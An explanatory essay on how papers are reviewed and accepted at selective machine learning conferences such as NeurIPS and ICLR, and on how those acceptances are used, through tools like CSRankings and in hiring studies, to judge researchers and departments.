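# Conference Acceptance as a Measure of Researchers

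## How does a paper get into a selective conference?

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work in conference proceedings. Selective conferences accept only a minority of submitted papers. In machine learning, the leading ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Universities and companies consider a person's papers at such conferences when they hire and promote researchers or admit doctoral students, and some department rankings count the same papers. A committee's decision about one paper therefore becomes evidence about a person. The strength of that evidence depends on how the committee makes its decision and on further assumptions about papers and the people who write them.

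### What a conference paper is

In most sciences, a conference talk is a preview, and the publication that counts comes later, in a journal. In computing, researchers submit a complete paper, their peers review it, and the version in the proceedings is usually the final publication. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies, has to keep explaining this to the rest of the university. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu et al., 2025), a short guide for deans and provosts, describes rigorously reviewed conferences as the field's primary place of publication, "on par with or preferred to journals".

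A journal takes submissions all year, and its editor can send a paper back for revision several times. A conference has one submission deadline and a fixed opening date, which in practice leaves time for one round of review before a paper is accepted or rejected. CRA's 1999 memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* listed the other differences at the time. A conference paper took about seven months to reach print and got four or five reviews, while a journal article took one to two years and got two or three. Conference authors also presented their work publicly to their peers, but they had tight page limits and little time to polish. Conferences are still faster, but it is less certain that their papers still get more reviews. Nearly all papers at NeurIPS 2021 had at least three, which is close to the number the memo gave for journals.

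Some branches of computing now combine the journal and conference systems by running a journal-style review first and holding the presentation afterwards. NeurIPS (2026) took 88 papers from three journals for presentation at its 2026 meeting, alongside those its own committees chose.

### One paper through review

Suppose that a doctoral student and her adviser send a paper to NeurIPS in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), by the four program chairs who ran the selection that year, is an unusually full account of it, with the dates, forms and numbers.

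The deadline is May 28. The student removes the authors' names and uploads the paper to OpenReview, a website conferences use for reviewing. Review is double-blind, so the authors do not learn who the reviewers are, and the reviewers are not supposed to learn who the authors are. Reviewers can still find out. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors post a signed copy online and only tells reviewers not to look for it. It also limits the main text to nine pages and forbids authors to submit the paper to another archival venue while NeurIPS is considering it, so they lose months if it is rejected. A paper that breaks the rules can be desk-rejected, meaning the chairs turn it down without judging its merits. The chairs of ICLR (2026) desk-rejected 779 papers, some for citing works that do not exist, a common result of using a language model to write without checking its output.

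The organisers then assign the paper to reviewers, who are unpaid researchers, often with submissions of their own at the same conference. Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to review, and the organisers combine the bids with software that matches papers to expertise. The area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers and recommends acceptance or rejection, can also suggest reviewers. Conflict rules exclude relatives, advisers, recent co-authors and people from the same institution, but a dishonest reviewer can still bid for a friend's paper. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs relied less on bids that year for this reason, and they thought the heavier use of automatic matching had probably introduced other kinds of errors.

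In 2021 the conference had more than 8,000 reviewers and 708 area chairs, with an average of about 13 papers per area chair. The 95 senior area chairs above them were mainly responsible for making sure that area chairs applied roughly the same standard for acceptance.

By August 3 nearly every paper has its three reviews. Each reviewer has commented on the paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance and has given it a rating, an overall score that in 2021 ran from 1 to 10. The form put words to the numbers. A 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold and a 5 marginally below it, while an 8 placed the paper in the top half of accepted papers. Reviewers also reported their confidence on a scale of 1 to 5, on which a 1 was an educated guess. (NeurIPS now uses ratings from 1 to 6 and asks reviewers to go easy on the two borderline values, 3 and 4.)

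The student's paper might get a 7, a 6 and a 4. She has a week to reply. She can correct a misunderstanding or report a new result, but under the present rules she cannot revise the paper at this stage. The reviewers read the reply, discuss the paper with her and with one another, and change their ratings if she has persuaded them. But the chairs of NeurIPS noticed in 2025 that some reviewers raised a score just to end the argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair.

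The area chair then writes a meta-review explaining the recommendation and picks one of four outcomes: reject, or accept as a poster, a spotlight or an oral presentation. The 2021 form also had a box for marking that a decision could move up or down, which helped the senior chairs find borderline cases. A paper with ratings of 7, 6 and 4, an average of 5.7, could well go either way. According to the handbook, area chairs should read the comments and not focus too much on the scores, though they only rarely overrule a unanimous set of reviewers. In 2025 the program chairs often followed area chairs who argued for a paper that reviewers disliked, and they rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair found a serious flaw late in the process. They also rejected 11 papers, regardless of the papers' quality, because a co-author had been grossly negligent in reviewing other people's work.

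NeurIPS 2021 notified authors of its decisions on September 28. It accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions (25.6%), with 2,019 as posters, 260 as spotlights and 55 as orals. The other conferences work in much the same way. The ICML (2026) reviewer instructions, for example, list bidding, assignment, review, reply and discussion, in that order.

### Why authors compete

Competition for limited space only partly explains a conference's acceptance rate. Program chairs do consider the venue's capacity, but the NeurIPS chairs wrote that in 2025 space "played a negligible role", because they had settled on fewer papers than the venue could take. Reviewers also have no quota. The handbook allows a reviewer to recommend accepting all of their assigned papers or rejecting all of them.

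The acceptance rate has hardly changed, though. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and in 2025 the main track accepted 24.52%, about one point less than in 2021. The chairs say they held to the standard of earlier years. That could be true if the mix of strong and weak papers stayed the same while submissions more than doubled. It seems at least as likely that people who calibrate thousands of decisions against one another end up grading partly on a curve. The 2021 rating form encouraged this, since its top three grades described a paper by its rank among accepted papers. The difference matters little to the student. About three in four submissions are rejected, and whether hers is accepted depends partly on what else was submitted that year.

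A conference's acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR reported a rate of 27.4% for 2026, or 5,355 acceptances out of 19,525 valid submissions. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers before a decision, and the committee accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that received one.

### From an accepted paper to its author

An employer who sees three NeurIPS papers on a CV may well not have read them. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* that the number of publications has grown so much that some peers may be unable to evaluate a candidate's work fully, and more evaluators resort to counting. A count of acceptances is useful to the employer only if acceptance shows that a paper is good, a good paper shows that its author is a good researcher, and a record of good papers predicts good future work, which is what the employer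 is paying for.

Each of these inferences is reasonable as a bet, and each can fail for its own reasons.

The usual argument for treating acceptance as a sign of a good paper is that venues with high standards publish significant work. Amato and colleagues accepted this argument with the reservation that strong venues publish some insignificant papers and weaker venues publish some excellent ones. They called the method "useful, but not definitive", the same words CRA's 1999 memo had used.

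Most papers have several authors, which makes it harder to infer from a good paper that any one of them is a good researcher. The order of the names is only a limited guide because conventions differ. Many subfields list authors by contribution, theorists tend to list them alphabetically, and others put the head of the group last. Publication rates also vary. In some areas a whole doctorate yields two or three papers, and in others a student may publish several in a year, so equal counts can reflect very unequal achievements.

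An employer reading a CV also cannot tell how many submissions lie behind the acceptances. A researcher who submits four papers, each with a 75% chance of acceptance, can expect three acceptances, and so can one who submits twelve papers with a 25% chance each. Their CVs look alike because people do not list their rejections. NeurIPS also keeps the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors choose to release them.

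Past papers may not predict future work, because they were produced in a particular laboratory, with its supervisor and computing budget, on a topic that happened to be in fashion. A new job may change all of these at once.

### Some words for measurement

A *proxy* is something easy to observe that people use in place of something hard to observe. An acceptance is a proxy for the quality of a paper, and a list of acceptances is a proxy for the ability of a researcher. How good a proxy is depends on its *reliability*, which is how far repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result, and its *validity*, which is how far it tracks what it is meant to measure.

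Suppose a doctor uses weight as a proxy for her patients' fitness. A good bathroom scale shows 80 kilograms today and 80 again five minutes later, so its reliability is high. But a rower and an office worker who never exercises can both weigh 80 kilograms, so weight has low validity as a measure of fitness. If a worn-out scale shows 76 and then 84, the doctor can weigh the patient ten times and take the average, but that won't help her distinguish the rower from the office worker.

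Conference decisions are reliable if a second committee, reading the same paper, would reach the same decision. The chairs of NeurIPS 2021 tested this on a sample of submissions, and the two committees often disagreed. Validity concerns what the decision measures. It comes up at every inference in the chain and is already difficult to establish for a single paper. Under the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), reviewers assess whether the submission is technically sound, which an expert can largely check during review. They also assess whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them, a forecast they have to make before most of those people have seen the paper.

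The link between acceptance and a researcher's later work weakens at each step of the chain. Correlation here runs from 0, for no linear relation, to 1, for a perfect one. If acceptance correlates at 0.7 with the quality of the paper, paper quality at 0.7 with the author's ability, and ability at 0.7 with the quality of later work, then one acceptance correlates with later work at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. It would explain about 12% of the differences between researchers in their later work. These figures are invented and fairly generous, and the multiplication assumes that each relation is linear and that there is no other route between the quantities. Several acceptances would be a better measure than one, since luck with reviewers tends to even out over many papers, but averaging would not fix the rest of the chain. In practice, an acceptance can also improve later work directly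 by helping someone get a better job.

Researchers know that employers count acceptances, and they change their behavior in response, which the discussion so far has not considered. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for scoring well on it.

Machine learning researchers also measure by proxy. They compare AI models using a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might consist of ten thousand photographs with correct labels, and a model's score would be the share it labels correctly. The score is a proxy for what people care about, which is whether the model can recognise what is in a picture it has never seen. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models by their score on a benchmark.

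## How did conference acceptance become a measure of researchers?

Around 1990, a computer scientist at an American university could publish at the best conferences in her field and still look unproductive when she came up for tenure, a permanent job, because university committees counted journal articles. This affected people who built computers and operating systems and ran experiments on them the most, since they published mainly at conferences. The National Science Foundation, a US government funding agency, asked for a study of their careers, which became the National Research Council's *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994).

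### The argument against counting journal articles

The study's committee surveyed experimental computer scientists. A substantial majority preferred conferences for reaching their peers, mostly because conferences are quick. A large majority also thought journals were much better for winning recognition from a university, and most of them attributed this to administrators' habits. Very few thought journals had more prestige or impact. The committee warned that its respondents might be unhappier than the average experimentalist. It did not try to document cases of people losing tenure for publishing in the wrong place.

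Several respondents had changed their research to suit the people judging them. One assistant professor had cut back on experiments in favour of more theoretical work, which journals accepted more readily. Another said their most substantial contributions would probably be ignored, and expected to earn tenure on more conventional work. So counting journal articles was already influencing research before conference papers replaced them as the measure.

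Papers of any kind may be a poor guide to this sort of work. Lawrence Snyder, who chaired the committee, asked about 20 computer scientists whether a professor should get tenure for inventing the computer mouse. Experimentalists tended to say yes and theoreticians no. The mouse's inventor, Douglas Engelbart, had described it in full technical detail, but many computer scientists recall first understanding its importance from a film of it in use.

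Universities still wanted papers, so the committee explained why the best conference papers deserved as much respect as journal articles. Most reviewers for a leading conference were well-known specialists on its program committee. A recent meeting of ISCA, the main conference on computer architecture, had averaged 4.4 reviews for each of 209 submissions. Journals usually asked three reviewers, and often one of them never replied. Journals had the big advantage of repeated revision. Their reviewers mostly asked whether the results were right and the weaknesses fixable, while conference reviewers paid more attention to whether the work was important and timely. A leading conference would therefore often reject a paper that a journal would have published after revision.

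In 1999 Snyder, David Patterson and Jeffrey Ullman made this case in the CRA memo on promotion and tenure, using figures on speed and numbers of reviews from the 1994 study. They reasoned that universities trust a journal article because an editor and reviewers must have been satisfied that the work was new and significant, and that the same applies to a conference paper if the conference reviews it as carefully.

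This is a good argument for treating the two alike, but it also means that conference papers share the weakness of journal articles. The three authors thought that either kind of publication was only indirect evidence of a researcher's impact, which is why they wrote "useful, but not definitive". For direct evidence, they recommended letters from people who knew the candidate's work and had used the software or hardware. They also accepted counts of users and downloads, but warned that popular software may contain no new idea.

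Their argument also depended on what conferences were like at the time. The National Research Council committee had likened the larger conferences, where it thought reviewing was "necessarily less focused", to the less demanding journals. NeurIPS received about a hundred times as many submissions in 2025 as that ISCA meeting did. It uses area chairs and matching software to handle them, so its size doesn't prove that its reviews are worse. But nobody can defend its decisions by saying that a small group of eminent people read most of the papers.

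The committee also distrusted the acceptance rate, which it called "at best a gross measure" of quality. A conference that takes 30 of 100 papers may well be better than one that takes 50 of 200, because the first may attract stronger submissions.

CRA has never recommended counting conference papers. In 2015 it urged universities to put quality above quantity, and in 2025 Amato and colleagues repeated the 1999 verdict on venues. They also worried that counting publications of every kind "may be a contributing factor" in a notable increase in abuses, including plagiarism, collusion rings (groups of reviewers who favour one another's papers) and submissions written largely by AI. Their caution is suitable, because they offered no data to separate counting from other causes, such as language models that make text easy to produce.

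### Which conferences count?

A dean can't count papers at good conferences without knowing which conferences are good. Specialists know this for their own subfield, but computer scientists as a whole agree surprisingly little. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,510 professors at US universities in 13 fields. Each professor listed venues they would like to publish in, then chose between pairs of them. From these choices the researchers worked out a top five for each person and for each field. People's own top fives agreed with their field's top five 71.3% of the time in economics but only 16.4% of the time in computer science, the lowest of the 13 fields.

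Much of this is due to specialization. A cryptographer has no reason to want a paper at a computer vision conference, and a random group of 100 computer scientists in the survey named 567 different venues, compared with 247 for physicists. Any single list of top venues in computer science therefore combines many small communities, and somebody has to decide which communities to include and where to draw the line in each.

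The most widely used list comes from CORE, the Computing Research and Education Association of Australasia, which grades conferences A\*, A, B or C. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) counted 768 conference names with a grade in the 2021 edition. CORE considers a conference's reputation along with figures such as citations and the acceptance rate, so a conference can improve one of the inputs to its grade by rejecting more papers. *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Hungary evaluates its computer scientists, estimates that about 6% of conference papers since 2000 appeared at A\* conferences, 11% at A conferences and 39% at conferences with no grade.

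The China Computer Federation has its own list, and several Chinese universities directly fund publication at top conferences. According to Tapolcai and colleagues, the Chinese lists differ very little from CORE's, and since the system began the presence of Chinese researchers has visibly grown at A\* and A conferences but stayed minimal at B and C. Chinese computing research has grown enormously for many reasons, but general growth should have raised the numbers at B and C conferences too, so the lists and the funding probably contributed.

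Some universities have their own lists. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues*, revised in April 2026, lists recognised journals and conferences in each area of computing. It puts an asterisk beside conferences that appear on CSRankings, a website that ranks departments.

### How CSRankings turns papers into a score

Emery Berger, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs *Computer Science Rankings* (CSRankings). The site divides computing into areas, such as machine learning or computer security, and gives each a short list of conferences. It takes its publication records from DBLP, a free bibliography of computer science, and ignores papers shorter than six pages. It credits full-time, tenure-track professors who can advise doctoral students in computer science.

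According to CSRankings' *FAQ*, each author of a paper earns 1/N of a credit, where N is the number of authors. If NeurIPS accepts the paper that a doctoral student and her adviser sent it, the adviser earns half a credit for the department. The student's half doesn't count because she isn't a professor. If she becomes one, her half will count too, which gives a department that cares about its rank a small extra reason to hire her. With a third author, each share would be a third of a credit, so the department would earn one third if that author were another student and two thirds if the author were another of its professors.

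The site then adds up each department's credits within each area and combines the areas with a geometric mean, after adding 1 to each total so that a single empty area doesn't reduce the whole score to zero:

score = [(a₁ + 1) × (a₂ + 1) × … × (aₙ + 1)]^(1/n)

Here a₁ is the department's credit in the first area and n is the number of areas. Suppose a user selects only machine learning and security, and the department has 8 credits in the first and 2 in the second. Its score is √(9 × 3), or about 5.20. The adviser's half credit in machine learning raises it to √(9.5 × 3), or 5.34. The same half credit from a security conference would raise it to √(9 × 3.5), or 5.61, almost three times the gain. The formula favours departments with some strength in every area. A department with 10 credits in each area scores 11, while one with 50 in one area and none in the other scores about 7.1.

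If the student had published at AISTATS, a machine learning conference that Washington State University recognises but CSRankings does not, the department would have earned no credit in the rankings.

### The defence

Berger mainly argues that people will use rankings anyway, so they should have a decent one. He admits that his ranking is bean-counting and says that it tries to "count the right beans". The code and data are public, so anyone can check a department's score or propose a correction. According to the CSRankings site, citation counts would be easier to manipulate because groups of researchers can agree to cite one another. Getting a paper into a top conference is difficult, and professors already want to do it.

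The alternative he had in mind was the ranking of doctoral programs by the magazine *US News and World Report*, which surveys department heads and directors of graduate studies. He and eight other computer scientists objected in *GOTO Rankings Considered Helpful* (Berger, Blackburn and colleagues, 2019) that a department's reputation takes years to catch up when the department improves, and that nobody knows enough about every department to grade them all. They called on departments to stop filling in the surveys. The magazine also publishes a global ranking, which had placed King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia fifth in the world for computer science. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *A Tale of Three Rankings* (2017) that three quarters of the global score came from Web of Science, a database made up mainly of journal articles, so the old rule about journals was now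 being applied to whole departments.

CSRankings looks good against that competition. *To PhD applicants* (2017) advised prospective students to consult it if they needed a ranking, because it was "defensible and open". Fortnow thought it passed the "smell test" and agreed fairly well with the magazine's reputation survey of American departments. That agreement is only mild evidence that the count measures something real, because professors form their opinions of other departments partly by seeing who publishes at the top conferences.

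### The critics

Fortnow nevertheless hoped that CSRankings would never become the main ranking. If it did, he thought, departments that wanted to climb would hire people who could produce many papers at major conferences, and professors and students would concentrate on quantity instead of risky, long-range work. He thought the site could give good rankings as long as nobody treated it as the main one, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

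Berger's claim that the count is hard to game holds better for one paper than for many. Making a weak paper look strong to several reviewers is hard, but researchers can raise their count much more easily by submitting more papers.

Dividing credit creates its own problem, because a professor who lets a second student join a paper loses a sixth of a credit. It also favours theorists, whose papers tend to have fewer authors, over people who build large systems in teams. Berger answers that without the division, anyone could inflate a department's score by adding names. He's right, and inflation seems the worse danger, because adding a name takes no effort, while leaving out a useful student may make the paper worse. Still, a department that took the score seriously would discourage collaboration.

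William Bowman, a programming languages researcher, doubts that the site measures anything a student should care about. Bowman (2025), *The Structure and Interpretation of Computer Science Academic Metrics*, describes it as a count of papers at an arbitrary set of conferences, divided by the number of authors. He started thinking about metrics after his department adopted a rule that everyone should publish roughly one paper a year. Supporters praised the rule as objective and transparent, and he replied that the number of chairs in a department is also objective and transparent.

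In *Why I Don't Recommend CSRankings.org*, Mark Guzdial, who studies how people learn computing, objected to the values behind the site's choice of conferences. An area qualifies only if at least 50 of the leading American research universities have published at its top conferences in the past ten years. Guzdial pointed out that this lets American universities decide what counts everywhere and delays the inclusion of new areas. Papers that computer scientists publish in the journals of other disciplines do not count. He also complained that researchers in his own area did not count towards their departments' rankings at all. The site now includes computer science education, but it counts only one conference, SIGCSE, and still omits the ones he named as his own venues.

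Guzdial also described how the ranking had spread from departments to individuals. Twice in one day, he heard colleagues use it to make decisions, when one praised a candidate for publishing in the conferences on the site's list and another said that hiring a particular person might raise the department's position. This is only one professor's anecdote, but the logic is hard to avoid, because once a department's rank is a sum over its professors, each professor and applicant has a known contribution to it. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026), an analysis of software engineering research, traces the same path from university rankings to promotion rules that count selective publications.

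### Is a paper the same amount of work everywhere?

Counting papers also treats them as roughly equal in value. CSRankings reduces this problem when comparing departments by combining areas with a geometric mean. A committee comparing two applicants has no such correction, even if the applicants work in areas with very different publication rates.

Zhongtang Luo of Purdue University proposed a way to compare the effort behind papers in different areas. *ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025) defines one point as the average effort behind one paper at a top machine learning conference. Because nobody records effort, Luo estimated it by dividing the number of professors working in an area by the number of papers at the area's top conferences from 2019 to 2023. A professor who published in two areas counted as half a person in each. Machine learning had about 1,717 professors and 22,851 papers, or 0.075 professors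 per paper. Programming languages had 278 professors and 736 papers, or 0.378 per paper. The ratio is 5.03, so one programming languages paper would represent as much work as about five at ICLR.

| Area | ICLR points per paper |
|---|---|
| Programming languages | 5.03 |
| Operating systems | 4.31 |
| Computer security | 3.15 |
| Algorithms and complexity | 3.03 |
| Machine learning | 1.00 |
| Computer vision | 0.83 |

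These figures assume that the average professor puts in the same effort in every area and that most of this effort goes into papers for top conferences, but neither assumption is quite true. Computational biology has the highest value, 5.34, and Luo acknowledged that researchers there often publish in journals, which his method leaves out. If machine learning professors have more students and money than others, their papers involve more labour than the method shows. Papers written entirely inside companies also add to the number of papers but not the number of professors, which makes machine learning papers seem to take even less effort.

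Even so, a fivefold gap is large, and its direction fits what Amato and colleagues wrote about publication rates in different areas. A committee would be right to expect fewer papers from a programming languages researcher than from a machine learning researcher, but not to use 5.03 as the exact adjustment.

Luo also scored 57 doctoral students and postdocs who had given job talks at one leading department in 2024 and 2025. They averaged about 7.5 points, counting only first-author papers. Candidates in computer systems averaged 9.7 and candidates in AI 5.3. Luo attributed the gap to departments' efforts to hire in AI. The points may also overstate the work behind a systems paper, and his data aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

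Bowman, who hated CSRankings, liked ICLR points. He argued that they would be hard to game, since anyone who switched to conferences worth more points would have to work harder for each paper. Luo was less sure. He warned that professors might move into high-scoring areas if universities rewarded the points, and he advised against using them as the sole criterion in hiring or promotion. Luo's worry seems better founded, because the points describe the average researcher in an area, and someone who finds programming languages papers easier than most would gain by moving there.

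### Hungary, where journals still count most

The complaints about CSRankings come mostly from places where conference papers already carry full weight. In Hungary the rules still resemble those that Snyder's committee criticised in 1994. Tapolcai and colleagues knew of only three doctoral schools in the country that explicitly recognised candidates' papers at good conferences. Elsewhere in Hungary, a young researcher must choose between journal articles, which lead to a doctorate and later grants at home, and top conference papers, which lead to a career abroad. Some researchers do both by turning an accepted conference paper into a journal article purely for domestic credit, which Tapolcai and colleagues call "double bookkeeping". At the Technion in Israel, by contrast, a doctoral student needs a first-author paper at an A\* conference.

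To see where the conference authors had gone, the researchers linked several databases and grouped 442 people by a score that counted an A\* paper as 1, an A paper as a third, and papers at lower conferences as less. Of the 56 people who scored at least 12, 43 now worked abroad and only 12 were still active in Hungarian research. Of the 228 people in the lowest group, with scores from 1 up to 3, 49 had gone abroad.

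The pattern is consistent with the rules driving the best conference authors away. But Hungary also competes with richer countries on salaries and laboratories, which would draw the same people abroad whatever the rules were. Moving can also help people reach the top category, since it is easier to publish at A\* conferences after joining a strong foreign group. The study, by Hungarian computer scientists who would benefit from a change in the rules, doesn't separate these effects. Its evidence on double bookkeeping is more direct and suggests a smaller problem than the name implies. The study found no journal article with the same title for about three quarters of the conference papers, although it would have missed longer versions published under new titles.

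Hungary began to change in 2026, when the contract that funds HUN-REN, the national research network, included A\* and A conference papers among its indicators. Tapolcai and colleagues want universities and grant panels to go further and automatically treat an A\* paper as equal to an article in the top tenth of journals, and an A paper as equal to one in the top quarter. This would be fairer to computer scientists than the present rules. It would also let a panel score a candidate without reading any of the papers, whereas the CRA memo of 1999 asked universities to get letters from people who knew the work.

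## Does an accepted paper change a career?

Researchers with more accepted papers tend to get better jobs, but the papers may not be the reason. A talented student in a well-connected laboratory would probably get both the acceptances and the job offers, whatever one committee decided about one submission. Measuring the effect of an acceptance itself requires comparing people who are otherwise similar. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) comes close to this comparison, using submissions to ICLR.

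### Papers and jobs among 150,000 researchers

The three economists began with correlations. They matched researchers who had published at the 89 computing conferences CSRankings uses with the job histories people post on LinkedIn. This gave them about 150,000 people who had published at least one paper between 2000 and 2023. They classed six employers as "top firms": Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft.

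These firms now compete with universities for the same people. Three years after finishing a doctorate in 2005, about 5% of researchers worked at one of the six and 26% had tenure-track jobs. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 11% and 15%. Money is an obvious reason. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 AI researchers through US census data and found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as wide as in 2001.

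Each AI conference paper a person published before graduating was associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of a first job at a top firm, or 0.7 points among people with doctorates. About 7.7% of the whole sample started at a top firm, so the 0.5-point difference is a relative increase of about 7%. Papers in other areas of computing were associated with a slightly lower chance of joining a top firm and a higher chance of staying in academia.

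AI papers had no measurable relation to getting a tenure-track job, which is odd if universities care so much about acceptances. This is probably because the people with the most AI papers also have the best offers from companies, so many of them never apply to be professors. These correlations reflect what researchers want as well as what employers want.

Publishing is also associated with later job moves. People at smaller companies who published an AI paper were roughly twice as likely to move to a top firm the next year, when the usual chance is about 1.5%. Wu, one of the three economists, had found the same in earlier work. In *Reveal or Conceal?*, Wu (2023) treated conference proceedings as public information about people whose other work is hidden inside a company. Computer scientists with doctorates who published were twice as likely to join a top technology firm the next year as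 similar coworkers who did not.

### Comparing accepted authors with rejected ones

ICLR publishes both accepted and rejected submissions, with their reviews and ratings. More than 80% of papers with an average rating above 6.5 out of 10 were accepted, and most below 5 were rejected. Between those ratings, some papers were accepted while others with similar ratings were rejected, partly because committees are inconsistent. Some rejected authors therefore closely resemble accepted ones.

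Miserocchi and colleagues could not simply compare papers just above and just below a cut-off, because ICLR has none. Area chairs use their own judgement, and the chance of acceptance rises smoothly with the average rating. They used a method called difference-in-differences instead. For each group, one measures how much the share working at top firms changed after the conference, and then subtracts the change among rejected authors from the change among accepted authors:

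effect = (accepted after − accepted before) − (rejected after − rejected before)

The sample includes only each author's first submission to ICLR and excludes people who already worked at a top firm the year before. In the raw data, the share at top firms rose by about 4.6 percentage points among rejected authors and by 2.4 points more among accepted ones.

But accepted authors had better papers and somewhat different backgrounds, so the economists reweighted the rejected authors. They estimated each author's probability p of acceptance from the paper's ratings, the number of co-authors, and the author's age, education, publications and recent jobs. They then gave each rejected author a weight of p/(1 − p), so one with a 75% chance of acceptance has a weight of 3 and one with a 10% chance has a weight of 1/9. They chose the weights so that the two groups had the same averages on all these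 characteristics. The most common rating on a paper, for example, averaged 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected ones before reweighting, and 6.3 for both afterwards.

With the weights, acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six top firms by 2.9 percentage points one year after the conference and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. The average effect over the period was 4.4 points, or one extra top-firm job for about every 23 accepted authors. That is a lot for one paper, given how few people get these jobs, but for the great majority of authors the decision made no difference to whether they got one.

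The estimates are less precise than the size of the study suggests. Miserocchi and colleagues describe about 18,000 first-time submitters from 2017 to 2020, of whom 5,826 were accepted. But their regressions contain 50,994 yearly observations, nine for each person, which works out to 5,666 people.

| Position the year before ICLR | People | Effect, raw data (points) | Effect, reweighted (points) | 95% range, reweighted |
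|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student or postdoc | 3,082 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.2 to 10.3 |
| Other academic job | 1,313 | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.2 to 3.6 |
| Smaller company | 1,271 | 0.8 | 4.2 | −1.6 to 9.9 |
| All | 5,666 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 1.5 to 7.2 |

### Who gains most

Students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after the doctorate) gain most, and for them the effect grows from 1.8 points in the year of the conference to 9.4 points three years later. This makes sense because one acceptance can be a large part of what an employer knows about a student, while an established professor already has a reputation.

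Some of the gain may come from being at the conference. Companies pay $5,000 to $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them booths, and they often hold recruiting events. Within a year, accepted students and postdocs were about 1 percentage point more likely to work for a sponsor outside the six top firms. The effect disappeared when the economists repeated the analysis with companies that sponsored ICLR the year before or the year after, so meeting recruiters in person does seem to help a little. The six top firms sponsor ICLR nearly every year, so it is impossible to tell how much of their hiring works the same way.

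Acceptance affected men's and women's careers differently. Among students and postdocs, accepted men were 9.4 percentage points more likely than comparable rejected men to be at a top firm three years later, and no more likely to have a tenure-track job. Accepted women were 2.8 points more likely to be at a top firm early on, but this advantage did not last. They were also 4 points more likely to be on the tenure track in the year of the conference and 7 points more likely one to two years after it. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities were trying to hire more women in these years. Women may also have preferred academic jobs or had worse offers from companies, and the data can't separate these explanations.

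The comparison included 2,354 men but only 728 women, so the estimates for women are noisy. The figures for men are also identical to those for all students and postdocs together, which is hard to reconcile with women gaining almost nothing at top firms. The general pattern, which also appears in the raw data, is more believable than the exact numbers.

### Would their careers have been the same anyway?

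The method assumes that, without the decision, accepted and comparable rejected authors would have had parallel careers. This is doubtful in the raw data. Even among people who weren't at a top firm just before the conference, accepted authors were more likely to have worked at one in earlier years. Three years before the conference, the gap was about 1 percentage point.

After reweighting, the difference disappears for the three years before the conference. This offers limited reassurance, because the weights force the groups to match on employment at a top firm in those same years. A better test would look at years that the weights ignore.

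The accepted papers still had a slightly higher average rating, 6.5 compared with 6.2 for the reweighted rejected papers. As a check, the economists paired 1,263 accepted authors with similar rejected ones and used a statistical model to predict acceptance from the text of the reviews. The average predicted chance of acceptance was 49% for the accepted papers and 40% for the rejected ones. So area chairs were probably responding to real differences that the ratings missed, and a company might notice the same differences in an interview. That would make the effect of acceptance look bigger than it is.

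Reweighting also nearly doubles the estimate, from 2.4 to 4.4 points, which is strange. If accepted authors were simply better already, making the groups comparable should shrink the gap. One possible reason is that the reweighted comparison depends heavily on a few highly rated rejected authors, whose careers could be unusual by chance. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty from sampling, doubles too.

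It is also unclear why the effect grows. Rejected authors can send the same paper to another conference a few months later, and many presumably succeed, so the study measures the value of getting in at the first attempt. One would expect that advantage to fade. It might grow because an early success leads to an internship and then a job, because students take a few years to graduate, or because accepted authors were slightly better researchers and employers gradually found out.

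Miserocchi and colleagues found that accepted authors were no more likely than rejected ones to report a full-time job on LinkedIn. This rules out one simple error, which would arise if accepted authors kept their profiles more up to date.

The safest estimate is 2 to 3 points in the first year, which every method in the study gives. The larger figures for later years could be right, but they depend much more on the weights.

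### What has changed since

The job histories end in 2023, and the most recent authors in the main estimates submitted to ICLR for its 2020 conference. Large language models did not appear among the topics of AI conference papers until 2022. The list of six top firms includes IBM but not OpenAI, Anthropic or NVIDIA, so a student who joined one of those three counts as not having reached a top firm.

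ICLR also accepts thousands of papers a year now, so having one accepted should distinguish an applicant less than it used to. But employers with more applicants need some way to shorten the list, which could make an acceptance matter more. Nobody has repeated the study on recent authors.

Once researchers join a top firm, outsiders can no longer judge them by the same measure, because they publish much less. Five years after the move, they published 57% less than researchers who had moved to tenure-track jobs, and 46% less at AI conferences. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computing papers a year as a result. They warn that this estimate is too high if people publish more than usual just before a move to attract an offer. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who go into industry also patent more, so some of the missing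 work appears in patents instead.

### What employers and universities ask for

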